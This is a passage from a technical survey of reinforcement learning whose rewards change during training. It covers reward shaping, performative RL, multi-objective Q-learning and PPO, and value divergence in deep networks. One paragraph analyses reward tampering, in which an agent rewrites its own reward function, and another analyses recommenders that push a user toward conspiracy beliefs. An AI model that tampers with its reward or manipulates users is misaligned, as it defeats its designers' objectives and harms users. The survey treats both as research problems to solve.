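Adding the agent's weights to the state would also make the reward a fixed function, but the proof still would not apply. The theorem requires the agent to visit each enlarged state again and again, which would not happen because weights rarely return to exactly the same values. The enlarged states would also need their own value estimates, which would add more weights.

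Drive reduction is a reasonable objective over a whole run. If zₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted sum of the reductions is

Σ γᵗ(zₜ − zₜ₊₁) = z₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗzₜ₊₁

The agent can't control the starting drive z₀, so it maximises this return by keeping later drives low. Most of each reward cancels against the next one, and reward shaping uses the same kind of cancellation.

### Shaping rewards that cancel

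Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives a reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it again and again instead of trying to win. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that an extra reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. On arriving in a state the agent gains its discounted potential, and on leaving it loses the potential again. Over an endless run, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

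For example, let the potential be 1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Touching the ball gives a reward of 0.9, and letting go one step later gives a reward of −1, which is worth −0.9 after discounting, so the loop's total discounted reward is 0.

The proof needs a bounded potential and the same γ in the shaping term as in the return. If runs can end, the potential must also be zero in the final states. Otherwise the return of a run that ends after T steps includes an extra γᵀΦ(s_T), which rewards the agent for ending in states with high potential.

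Murphy notes that with a table, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the value estimates at Φ. With features, a fixed potential changes only b, but the features then have to represent the original values minus the potential. In the earlier example with true values of 5.5 and 4.5, an agent with only a constant feature settled on 5 for both states. If the potential is (5.5, 4.5), the shaped values are both zero, and the agent can represent them exactly. A badly chosen potential can make the approximation worse, so the guarantee about the optimal policy applies only when the learned values are accurate.

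### Shaping with the agent's own estimates

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if the potential changes during learning and never converges. The shaping terms cancel because the agent loses exactly as much potential when it leaves a state as it gained when it entered. If an update changes the potential in between and the agent loses the new amount, the difference remains as an extra reward or penalty.

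Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, used a multiple η of the agent's current value estimate as the potential, so it changes with every update. The Q-learning target becomes

r − η maxₐ Q(s, a) + γ(1 + η) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The shaping rewards do not cancel exactly along a run here, so the convergence proof uses a contraction argument instead. The contraction factor is |η| + γ|1 + η|, which is below 1 when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The condition γ + L < 1 gives the same upper limit, because the shaping reward's sensitivity L is η(1 + γ) for positive η. With γ = 0.9, the upper limit is about 0.053.

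The state values converge to V\*/(1 + η), where V\* lists the optimal values without shaping. Within a state, shaping lowers the values of all actions by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. (The printed theorem gives the final potential as V\*/(1 + η), but the proof correctly gives ηV\*/(1 + η).)

For TD(0) with features, the feedback has a particularly simple effect:

average update = b − (1 + η)Aθ

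The estimate only rescales the matrix A, which remains positive definite for every η above −1. With small enough steps, on-policy learning is therefore stable far beyond the limit for Q-learning. Adamczyk and colleagues equivalently describe the updates as ordinary TD(0) with step size α(1 + η) and reward r/(1 + η).

Their experiments also tested values of η above the limit in the proof. In a small gridworld with γ = 0.8, learning was fastest at about three times the limit and needed roughly 20 per cent fewer steps. On 40 Atari games with γ = 0.99, the best overall setting was η ≈ 2, about 400 times the limit. Scores rose by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and fell in 6. These counts are biased in the method's favour, because Adamczyk and colleagues chose the best of six non-zero settings for each game from five runs per setting.

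### Slow feedback

If the reward changes much more slowly than the estimates, the agent has time to learn the correct values for each version of the reward. Vivek Borkar's 1997 theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation formalizes this. It updates a fast variable and a slow one with different step sizes, such as 1/t^0.6 and 1/t, so that the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one shrinks to zero. The fast variable then behaves as if the slow one were constant, and the slow variable behaves as if the fast one had already converged.

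There is one main condition for each equation. For every fixed value of the slow variable, the fast variable must converge to a single point, and that point must change gradually as the slow variable changes. The slow equation must converge when the fast variable in it is replaced by that point. The usual conditions on noise and bounded estimates also apply.

Slowing the feedback does not make it safe. To illustrate, let m be a slow running average of the one-state agent's estimate, and let the reward be 1 + cm. For a fixed m, the estimate settles at V = 10(1 + cm). The slow equation is then

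dm/dt = V − m = 10 − (1 − 10c)m

With c = 0.05, both variables approach 20. With c = 0.1 they grow steadily, and with c = 0.2 they grow exponentially, as they did without the delay. The estimate follows the current reward closely, but the reward keeps growing.

Actor-critic methods often use two timescales, updating the value estimates quickly and the policy slowly. Methods that gradually raise a penalty while the agent violates a constraint also often use two timescales.

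### Rewards that respond to the policy

Estimates can also influence the reward through the agent's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If other drivers learn that a type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it more often. The reward for driving carefully on one occasion then depends on how often the car drives carefully in general.

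Some learners estimate action values and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy converges and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the final policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows this policy. A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transition probabilities change continuously with the policy, but it may not be a good policy, and the learner may not find it.

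Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, shows how a learner can settle on a bad policy. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that always contains a small prize. A predictor who knows the agent's policy puts a large prize in the opaque box if it expects the agent to leave the second box. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent that takes only the opaque box with probability p earns 10p on average when it does so and 5 + 10p when it takes both. Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5, even though always taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

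In another puzzle, Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death tries to predict its choice. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, staying earns 10(1 − p) on average and fleeing to Aleppo earns 10p. Only p = 1/2 is ratifiable. An ε-greedy agent whose exploration fades gives almost all the probability to one city, so its policy cannot converge. Its estimates stay between 0 and 10, but the city with the higher estimate keeps changing.

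A softmax agent, which chooses more smoothly by giving higher-valued actions higher probability, can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose uniformly at random, but learning pushes the policy away from it. If the agent becomes greedy slowly, it does not converge in this problem. A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays against a copy of itself and earns 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable.

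### Retraining and regularisation

A company often deploys a policy, collects data on how the world responds, and retrains. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studied this cycle for supervised learning, in which a model's predictions change the data it later receives. It proved that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough compared with the curvature of the training loss, and that it can fail to converge otherwise.

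Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to rewards and transition probabilities that respond to the policy. They call a policy stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates. In each round of retraining, the learner treats the current environment as fixed and finds the best policy for it.

Without further measures, small changes in the environment can cause large changes in the policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent that starts by always staying switches to always fleeing, then back again, and never stops. Regularisation, here a penalty on extreme policies, makes the response gradual. For example, let the penalty be λ/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities. Retraining then changes p to

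p_new = 1/2 − (10/λ)(p − 1/2)

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 20, the distance from 1/2 halves in every round. With λ below 10, the policy ends up alternating between the two cities, unless it starts at exactly 1/2.

The general theorem of Mandal and colleagues describes a policy by its discounted visit counts. It assumes that the reward changes by at most ε_r times the change in these counts, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times that change. With S states and a quadratic penalty on the counts, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

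λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

The required λ can be very large. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transition probabilities, it must exceed about 76,000. If there are four actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10 but the penalty is at least 95,000, so the resulting policy would hardly depend on the reward.

Much weaker regularisation was enough in their experiments, which used a gridworld where other agents could override the learner's moves. With λ = 1, retraining settled when these agents responded gradually to the learner's policy, but not when they responded abruptly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extended the convergence result to problems with many states whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

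*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) studies agents whose reward depends on their own model of the world, which they refit after each deployment to the data their policy produced. This refitting creates feedback between policy and reward without any change in the outside world. The paper states a sensitivity assumption similar to that of Mandal and colleagues but leaves the convergence analysis to future work.

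### Stable policies and optimal policies

Retraining can converge to a stable policy that earns less reward than another policy would. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the agent chooses a with probability p, a earns 1/2 − εp and b earns 1/2 + εp. The average reward is 1/2 + ε(p − 2p²), which is highest at p = 1/4. But b earns more than a whenever p is positive, so retraining moves p to zero, where b's extra reward disappears. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the stable policy has a discounted return of 5, and the best policy has 5.25.

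A learner can search for the best policy by trying slightly different policies and measuring the average reward of each after the environment has responded to it. In Newcomb's problem, the average reward is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking one box, so this learner would discover that taking one box more often raises the average reward.

Chen and Huang (2025) used this approach in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* to give the first polynomial-time guarantee of reaching the best policy. They add a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ, to the objective. If λ is large enough relative to how strongly and abruptly the environment responds, any policy that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Their theorem also assumes that every policy visits each state with some minimum frequency.

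Again, λ must be large. With 10 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a reward that changes by at most 0.01 times the change in the policy, λ must be at least 800 under the formula, even if transition probabilities are fixed. The bonus could then exceed 11,000, while the total reward is at most 10. The guarantee concerns the policy that maximizes the sum of reward and bonus.

### Mixtures of policies

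Rewards may jump when the policy changes slightly, which violates every sensitivity condition. Suppose action a earns 1 if the agent chooses it less than half the time and 0 otherwise, and action b earns 1 exactly when a earns 0. No single policy is stable, because one action always earns more and the agent has a reason to choose it more often. But suppose the agent picks one of two policies with equal probability at the start of each run, where one chooses a with probability 0.49 and the other with probability 0.5. Each action then earns 0.5 on average, and the agent earns 0.495. If the environment still responds to the original policies, switching to any fixed policy would earn the agent 0.5, a gain of only 0.005.

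Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such mixtures exist for any bounded reward response, even a discontinuous one, if the transition probabilities are fixed. The learner multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value, rescales the probabilities, and deploys the result. After T rounds, the mixture of all deployed policies is stable up to an error of

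√(ln A / 2T)/(1 − γ)²

where A is the number of actions. With four actions and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 690,000 deployments. The individual policies may keep changing forever, and a stable mixture may still earn less than the best policy.

Changing transitions are harder because their effects multiply along a run. Mandal illustrates this with a chain of steps that the agent must survive to earn a reward. One of two actions is always safe and the other fails with a fixed probability, and the environment responds by making whichever action the agent uses more the unsafe one. With 10 steps and a failure probability of 0.2, an agent that mixes evenly survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each action is the safe one in half of the runs, an agent that always takes the same action survives with probability (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 55 per cent. The evenly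 mixing agent can improve its chance of survival by changing its choices at all ten steps together, but not by changing only one.

Mandal therefore distinguishes local from global stability. A mixture is locally stable if no small change to the policies brings a first-order gain, and the learner can always achieve this approximately. Global stability requires that no change of any size brings a gain. If transition probabilities stay within distance ε_P of some fixed set of probabilities, Mandal guarantees global stability only up to a remaining error of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this error is 9, almost as large as the highest possible value of 10.

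Mandal also proved a lower bound on the error, proportional to ε_P, but only for learners with a limited number of runs. With 20 actions and ε_P = 0.01, the bound applies up to about 8,300 runs. In the survival chain, an error proportional to ε_P² can remain no matter how much data the learner has.

### Rewards that drift for outside reasons

Rewards that change independently of the agent are easier to handle. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) studies environments that switch at random between hidden modes. When only the reward switches, tabular TD learning and Q-learning converge to the values for the average reward.

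They state the same result for transition probabilities, but their formula is not exact if modes tend to persist. Two steps in the same mode apply the same transition matrix twice, and the average of squared matrices generally differs from the square of the average matrix.

If the reward changes on a fixed schedule, the agent can learn separate values for each time step. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that Q-learning adapted in this way converges. In their gridworld, the adapted version found the best routes and ordinary Q-learning did not.

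When drift has no known pattern, there may be no final answer to converge to, so theorems instead bound the agent's regret, which here is the reward it loses relative to the best policy at each moment. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (Jali, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-timescale actor-critic method that restarts regularly to explore again. If Δ is the total change in rewards and transition probabilities over T steps, the average regret per step is at most of order (Δ/T)^(1/6), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the size of the table. The average regret goes to zero if Δ grows more slowly than T.

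Reward feedback does not fit this framework easily, because the agent's own learning changes the reward. In the one-state example with c = 0.2 and a constant step size, the reward changes faster the longer the agent learns, so the average change per step has no upper limit.

### Which reward counts

When an agent can change its reward, designers also have to decide which version of the reward it should maximise. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose users change their preferences, sometimes because of the system itself. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob, who rates this at −100 at first and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist.

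If the objective scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, the best policy over more than two steps is always to show him conspiracy theories, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks implicitly use this objective. If the objective instead scores every step by his initial preferences, the system leaves him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective keeps him one. Each of the eight objectives they compare can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

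Bob's preferences can be part of the state, like the animal's water level. Each objective then defines an ordinary decision problem, though some objectives also require the state to include part of the history. Q-learning can converge on any of these problems, but convergence does not help a designer choose between the objectives.

An agent may also be able to interfere directly with the process that computes its reward. Tom Everitt and co-authors analysed this problem, called reward tampering, in 2021. Suppose an agent receives 1 per step but can use one step, without reward, to change its reward function to give 10 per step. With γ = 0.9, working normally is worth 10 and tampering is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, so an agent that maximises the rewards it will actually receive learns to tamper. One remedy that Everitt and co-authors discuss is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current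 reward function. Each later step is still worth 1 under the original function, so tampering is worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the agent keeps working.

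## Tests of learning with several rewards

In a problem small enough to solve by hand, experimenters know the best policy in advance. If an agent learns a different policy, they can change one part of the problem or the algorithm at a time until they find the cause. These experiments cannot show how often the same failure occurs in larger problems.

Most of the small experiments with several rewards test vector-valued Q-learning, which takes the action whose list of estimates has the highest utility. The contraction proof does not cover this method when the utility is non-linear.

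### Value function interference

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on a single choice between two actions, with three objectives. The utility of a return (x, y, z) is 2x − yz. The first action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both are worth 9. The second always returns (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7. The first action is always better, but Q-learning stores its average return, (7, −3, −3), which is worth 5, so the agent prefers the second. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference.

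The experiment had 100 trials for each combination of learning rate (the step size α) and exploration rate, and each trial lasted 500 episodes (complete runs through the problem). Only one trial with a learning rate of 0.7 or below ended with the right action. Very high rates worked because they keep the estimate close to the latest outcome. The first action looks better only when its estimate is close to one of its two outcomes, within about 15 per cent of the distance between them, and a learning rate of 0.9 guarantees this. In most random problems, however, such a high rate would make the estimates too noisy to be useful.

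The agent's estimates are accurate averages, so more data would not help. They suit SER, which takes the utility of the average return, and the second action is better by that criterion. To optimize ESR, which averages the utility of each run's return, the agent needs information that the averages do not contain.

Interference can also occur in a deterministic environment. In a second problem, the agent moves from state A to either B or C. In B it chooses between returns of (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and in C between (8, −3, −3) and a much worse return. Going to B is best under both criteria. But the two actions in B tie, and Q-learning programs usually break ties at random. The estimate for going to B then drifts towards the average of the two returns, which is worth 5, and the agent goes to C instead.

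This problem cannot occur with a single reward, because tied actions have equal values and averaging equal values doesn't change them. It also cannot occur with a linear utility, because any mixture of two equally good lists is as good as either list.

One fix is to break ties the same way every time. When the agent always took the lower-numbered action, 1,493 fewer trials ended in C, a drop equal to almost 30 per cent of all trials. This rule also slightly favours B, because going to B is the lower-numbered action in A. The opposite rule still prevented 1,385 errors, so most of the improvement came from removing the randomness. However, with some settings, most or all trials still failed.

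Vamplew and colleagues suspected that the agent's preferred action in B kept changing during learning. To encourage exploration, they had set the initial estimates too high, so each attempt lowered the estimate of the chosen action and made the other one look better next time. To test this, they reduced the first number in one of B's returns by 0.0001. The best return available in B stayed the same, yet almost all trials now succeeded, even with random tie-breaking, because the difference stopped the agent from switching between the two actions.

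Deep Q-networks also change their preferred actions very often, so versions with several objectives may be especially prone to interference, though Vamplew and colleagues tested only tabular methods. They suggest storing the whole distribution of returns for each action, or applying ordinary Q-learning to the increase in utility at each step. The second method learns the utility directly but does not keep separate estimates for each objective.

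### Rewards after training

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out a practical drawback of methods that add past rewards to the state. Because the policy depends on accumulated rewards, the agent must keep measuring them even after the policy is fixed, unlike an agent with a single reward. This may require sensors that exist only in the laboratory.

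A learned model can predict the missing rewards, but the best policy may change when the agent relies on those predictions. In the earlier two-step example, with rewards of (4, 0) and (0, 4) instead of (1, 0) and (0, 1), an agent that sees the first reward always scores 4. A model predicts the average, (2, 2), which the agent can't use to decide what to choose, so it scores 2 on average. A safe alternative that always returns (3, 3) would be better. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training with the model's predictions from the start if real rewards will be unavailable later.

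### Overestimated values

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because the maximum in its target favours estimates that are too high by chance. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, an agent with one reward still chooses the best action, but an agent with several rewards and a non-linear utility may not.

Vamplew and colleagues took ten policies from a game in which a submarine searches for treasure and should return quickly. They skipped the learning, added errors to the true values, and checked which policy then looked best. They did this 1,000 times for each of three utilities, with random weights or thresholds:

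- a weighted sum
- the Chebyshev utility, which depends on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point
- a threshold utility, which counts treasure only if the time is acceptable.

Adding the same error to every value never changed the choice under the weighted sum. Under the threshold utility, even small errors caused many wrong choices, and large ones made almost every choice wrong. The Chebyshev utility was in between. For example, suppose the threshold utility sets a time limit of 13, and a policy collects 18.5 units of treasure in a time of 14. If all values are 2.5 too high, its time appears to be 11.5, which is within the limit, and it rises from eighth place to first.

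When each policy had its own random errors, the weighted sum also led to wrong choices, though fewer than the threshold utility did. The Chebyshev utility led to more wrong choices than the weighted sum, but when the errors were large, its wrong choices were slightly less serious relative to the worst possible choice. The experiment measures sensitivity to overestimation, not how much overestimation actual learning would produce.

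### Space Traders

Thresholds also cause trouble in Space Traders, a task that Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) studied in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*. A trader flies from planet A to planet B with a shipment and returns with the payment. On each leg the agent can fly indirectly, which is slow but always works, fly directly, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, or teleport, which takes no time and succeeds 85 per cent of the time. This gives nine deterministic policies. The agent should minimise the average time while completing at least 88 per cent of its trips. The most relevant policies are:

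| Policy | First leg, second leg | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | direct, indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| ID | indirect, direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| II | indirect, indirect | 100% | 22 |
| IT | indirect, teleport | 85% | 12 |
| TI | teleport, indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

Ding and colleagues considered only deterministic policies, of which DI is the best. An agent that could randomise would do better by following TI on 80 per cent of trips and II on the rest, which gives 88 per cent success and an average time of 11.2.

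The experiment used twenty trials of 20,000 episodes each. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, only one trial ended with DI. Thirteen ended with ID, four with II and two with IT, which misses the threshold. When the learning rate fell steadily to zero during training, all twenty ended with ID.

The decaying rate removes the noise in the estimates. With a constant rate of 0.01, the estimated success rate of a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time typically fluctuates by about 2 percentage points, which is also the policy's margin above the threshold. The policy that looks best therefore keeps changing, and the result depends on when training stops.

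Without noise, the agent reliably makes the same mistake. When it reaches planet B, it has not yet received any reward for success, whichever way it came. A direct return flight succeeds 90 per cent of the time and is faster than an indirect one, so the agent chooses it. Two direct flights would succeed only 81 per cent of the time, so the agent has to fly the first leg indirectly. To find DI (direct out, indirect back), the agent at planet B would have to take into account the trips that failed on the first leg, but its local estimates leave those trips out.

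### Three attempted repairs

Ding and colleagues first changed the reward for a failed trip from 0 to −1 on the success objective, and lowered the threshold to 0.76 to match. After a direct first leg, the agent arrives at planet B with an expected reward of −0.1. A direct return would bring the total to 0.7, below the threshold, while an indirect return would bring it to 0.9, so the agent correctly chooses the indirect flight. This change stops working if an extra state delays the penalty for a failed first leg, because the expected reward on arrival at planet B is then zero again. In that case, the agent did not find DI in any of the twenty trials.

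The second repair, an algorithm called MOSS, keeps statistics on how often the agent reaches each state and on the average return of episodes that miss it. It uses these statistics to estimate each action's effect on the average return over all episodes. To test whether this works more generally, Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs, which makes ID the best policy. MOSS still chose DI. Its statistics include exploratory episodes, so the agent seems to miss planet B sometimes even when its preferred first leg is safe, and a direct return then appears to fall below the threshold. This excess caution happens to lead to the right choice in the original task. A version that gathered the statistics in a separate phase did not solve the problem.

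In the third repair, the agent makes no decision at planet B. It commits to one of the nine complete policies at the start of each episode and learns a value for each policy. This works with a decaying learning rate, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, reaching about 3.5 billion with three actions and 20 states.

The final policies in all these tests were:

| Method and task | Learning rate | DI | ID | II | IT | TI | Other |
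|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | constant | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Original method | decaying | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure | constant | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty for failure | decaying | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for failure, extra state | constant | 0 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| MOSS | constant | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| MOSS | decaying | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
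| MOSS, swapped times (ID is best) | constant | 15 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| MOSS, swapped times (ID is best) | decaying | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete policies | constant | 14 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Complete policies | decaying | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every test with a decaying learning rate, all twenty trials reached the same policy, but in two of the five tests that policy was wrong. Agreement between trials is therefore weak evidence that a policy is right.

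### Non-linear utilities inside PPO

Neural agents often learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected, and makes actions with positive advantages more likely. It clips the update to avoid large changes in the policy. For example, once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely than before, it no longer contributes to the update.

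Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried four ways to combine objectives non-linearly in PPO, and report that all of them failed:

| Variant | Change to PPO | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximum | Combines the objectives' clipped gains through exponentials | Unstable when strong, and much like a weighted sum when weak |
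| Anchor | Adds to each advantage the gap between a target return and the estimated value | Unstable, because the gap does not depend on the action |
| Nash bargaining | Gives more weight to objectives that are closer to their worst-case return | Small errors in the estimates produce large weights |
| Hybrid | Combines objectives non-linearly only while PPO is not clipping | Weights change abruptly |

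Their general explanation is that the clipping threshold suits updates proportional to the advantage. A non-linear combination rescales the updates by factors that change with the data, so the same threshold becomes too loose for some updates and too strict for others. For the anchor variant, they add that PPO no longer receives a valid advantage. If a bad action has an advantage of −1 and the gap is 3, PPO makes that action more likely. Without clipping, a term that depends only on the state would cancel on average, though it would still add noise.

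Ambadkar and colleagues describe these failures without giving scores, so it is hard to judge how severe they were. The smooth maximum is also a poor test of non-linear utilities because it combines the objectives' gains within a single update, and those gains start near zero for every objective, whatever its return. An agent could instead calculate each objective's weight from its expected returns, as gradient methods for concave utilities do, and keep the weights fixed during each update. PPO would then receive an ordinary advantage for a weighted reward.

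Their own algorithm still uses a weighted sum but clips each objective before adding. Suppose an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9, each weighted 0.5, and its probability has already risen by more than 20 per cent. The weighted sum is +0.05, so ordinary PPO clips it and makes no change. With separate clipping, only the +1 term is clipped, and the −0.9 term makes the action less likely. This changes PPO's updates when objectives conflict, but it does not maximise the weighted sum more exactly, since here it lowers the probability of an action whose weighted advantage is positive.

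Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the learned policies match or beat. On a simulated humanoid robot, separate clipping raised it from 150,000 to 376,000, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. On a one-legged robot, it rose only from 123,000 to 130,000.

In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) trained a robot to search for objects while limiting its exposure and exploring the area. With the non-linear Chebyshev utility, PPO reached a hypervolume of 0.122, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum. Smoothed versions scored between 0.125 and 0.200, and higher the closer they came to a weighted sum.

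Their full method reached 0.291, with less variation. It adjusts the smoothing during training, clips each objective separately, and removes conflicting parts of the objectives' gradients. The adaptive smoothing seems to matter little, because the same method with fixed smoothing scored between 0.262 and 0.290. The score fell to 0.187 when the conflicting parts were left in. In the printed update rule, the Chebyshev weights affect only how the agent learns its value estimates, and the policy follows an unweighted sum of the adjusted gradients. The improvement is therefore better evidence for handling each objective separately than for non-linear utilities.

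Designers can also apply a non-linear utility to the rewards at each step before passing them to PPO. Clipping then works as intended, but the stepwise utilities may not add up to the utility of the totals, as in the example of speed and safety. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *GraphAllocBench*, a set of 19 problems in which an agent allocates a city's resources. The mismatch matters less there because the benchmark scores the final allocation. With a smoothed Chebyshev utility, PPO was the most robust of four methods on the hardest problems, although it still missed parts of trade-off curves with dents and gaps.

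*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method without PPO also learned with a smoothed Chebyshev-type utility. On a simulated running robot, the method's hypervolume was 19 per cent lower with this utility than with a weighted sum.

### Variation between seeds

Jiang and colleagues report results for each of five seeds instead of only an average. Results varied much more between seeds when rewards changed abruptly than in a smooth problem with the same structure.

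They also found that a method can achieve a high hypervolume and still produce poor policies. On three problems, the method with the best coverage produced sets in which only 9 to 22 per cent of the solutions were not beaten by another in the same set. On a problem with 100 types of demand, a graph neural network had about four times the hypervolume of a simpler network, but followed the user's priorities less closely.

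Five seeds may be too few to compare similar methods. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the confidence intervals overlapped for most of the training, and the ranking of the methods was unclear. The average interval width fell from about 90 per cent with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On the hardest tasks, it was about 30 per cent even with ten seeds. If the robot-search results vary as much, five seeds cannot show which level of smoothing is best, because the scores differ by at most 11 per cent.

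## Experiments with deep networks and moving rewards

The counterexamples prove that value estimates can diverge, but they don't show how often this happens in trained networks. To count such cases, experimenters need a limit that no correct estimate can exceed. For an agent that plays Atari games with rewards clipped to [−1, 1] and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this limit is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

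### Values beyond the limit

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained 336 variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, three times each, for about 20 million frames per run. Every variant combined the three elements of the deadly triad. With plain Q-learning, value estimates went beyond ±100, which the paper calls soft divergence, in 61 per cent of runs. Estimates often passed a million but usually fell back below 100. No run produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

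The absence of overflow is weak evidence that the estimates were bounded. The agents used Adam, an optimiser that limits how far each weight moves per update to roughly the step size, here 0.0001. Over about 1.2 million updates, a weight could move by only about 120, too little for these networks to output numbers near 10³⁸, where overflow begins. The estimates' return to values below 100 is better evidence that their growth was temporary.

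Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this temporary growth by adding a second weight, u, to the two-state example, so that the estimates are θ(1 + u) and θ(2 + u). With γ = 0.9, very small steps and both states updated equally often, the estimate for state 2 rises from 2 (at θ = 1 and u = 0) to about 10.8 and then falls to zero. As u grows, the ratio of the two estimates falls from 2 towards 1.25, and the updates in state 2 start to outweigh those in state 1.

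The variants differed in how they used the triad. DQN draws its updates from a replay buffer, a store of past steps, and some variants favoured steps with large TD errors, which makes the data more off-policy. For plain Q-learning, the shares of runs with soft divergence were:

| Design choice | Less soft divergence | More soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards used before the next estimate | ten: 21% | one: 94% |
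| Network size | small: 53% | larger: 67% |
| Choice of past steps | uniform: 52% | strongly favouring large errors: 77% |

Larger networks soft-diverged more often, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to be more stable because they can store values almost separately, like a table. Double Q-learning, which picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with a frozen copy, soft-diverged in about 10 per cent of runs, whatever the network size. Swapping the two networks' roles reduces overestimation but leaves the target values unfrozen, and 33 per cent of those runs soft-diverged.

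### Wider networks and more updates

Many newer agents use larger networks and update them several times per step of experience. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies this combination in 612 training runs on simulated robots. Most runs used soft actor-critic, a method that also rewards randomness in the policy. The critics had two hidden layers of 2,048 units, and a guard stopped any run whose critic loss passed 10⁸ or whose average critic value passed 10⁶.

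With four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on a two-legged walker and 11 of 32 on a four-legged robot within 80,000 steps. It stopped none of 40 runs on three other tasks. With standard networks of 256 units per layer and smaller batches, it stopped none of 24 walker runs, even with 16 updates per step, whereas it stopped all ten runs of the wide version. Network width and batch size changed together, so the comparison does not show which mattered.

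These counts depend on the threshold and the length of training. In 30 of the 33 walker runs that the guard did not stop, the estimates were still rising at the end. In all 72 stopped runs that Bu and colleagues fitted, the estimates grew more slowly than exponentially before the stop, unlike those in the linear two-state example. Because the guard ended those runs, it is unknown whether their estimates would have recovered, as many did on Atari.

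### Normalisation layers

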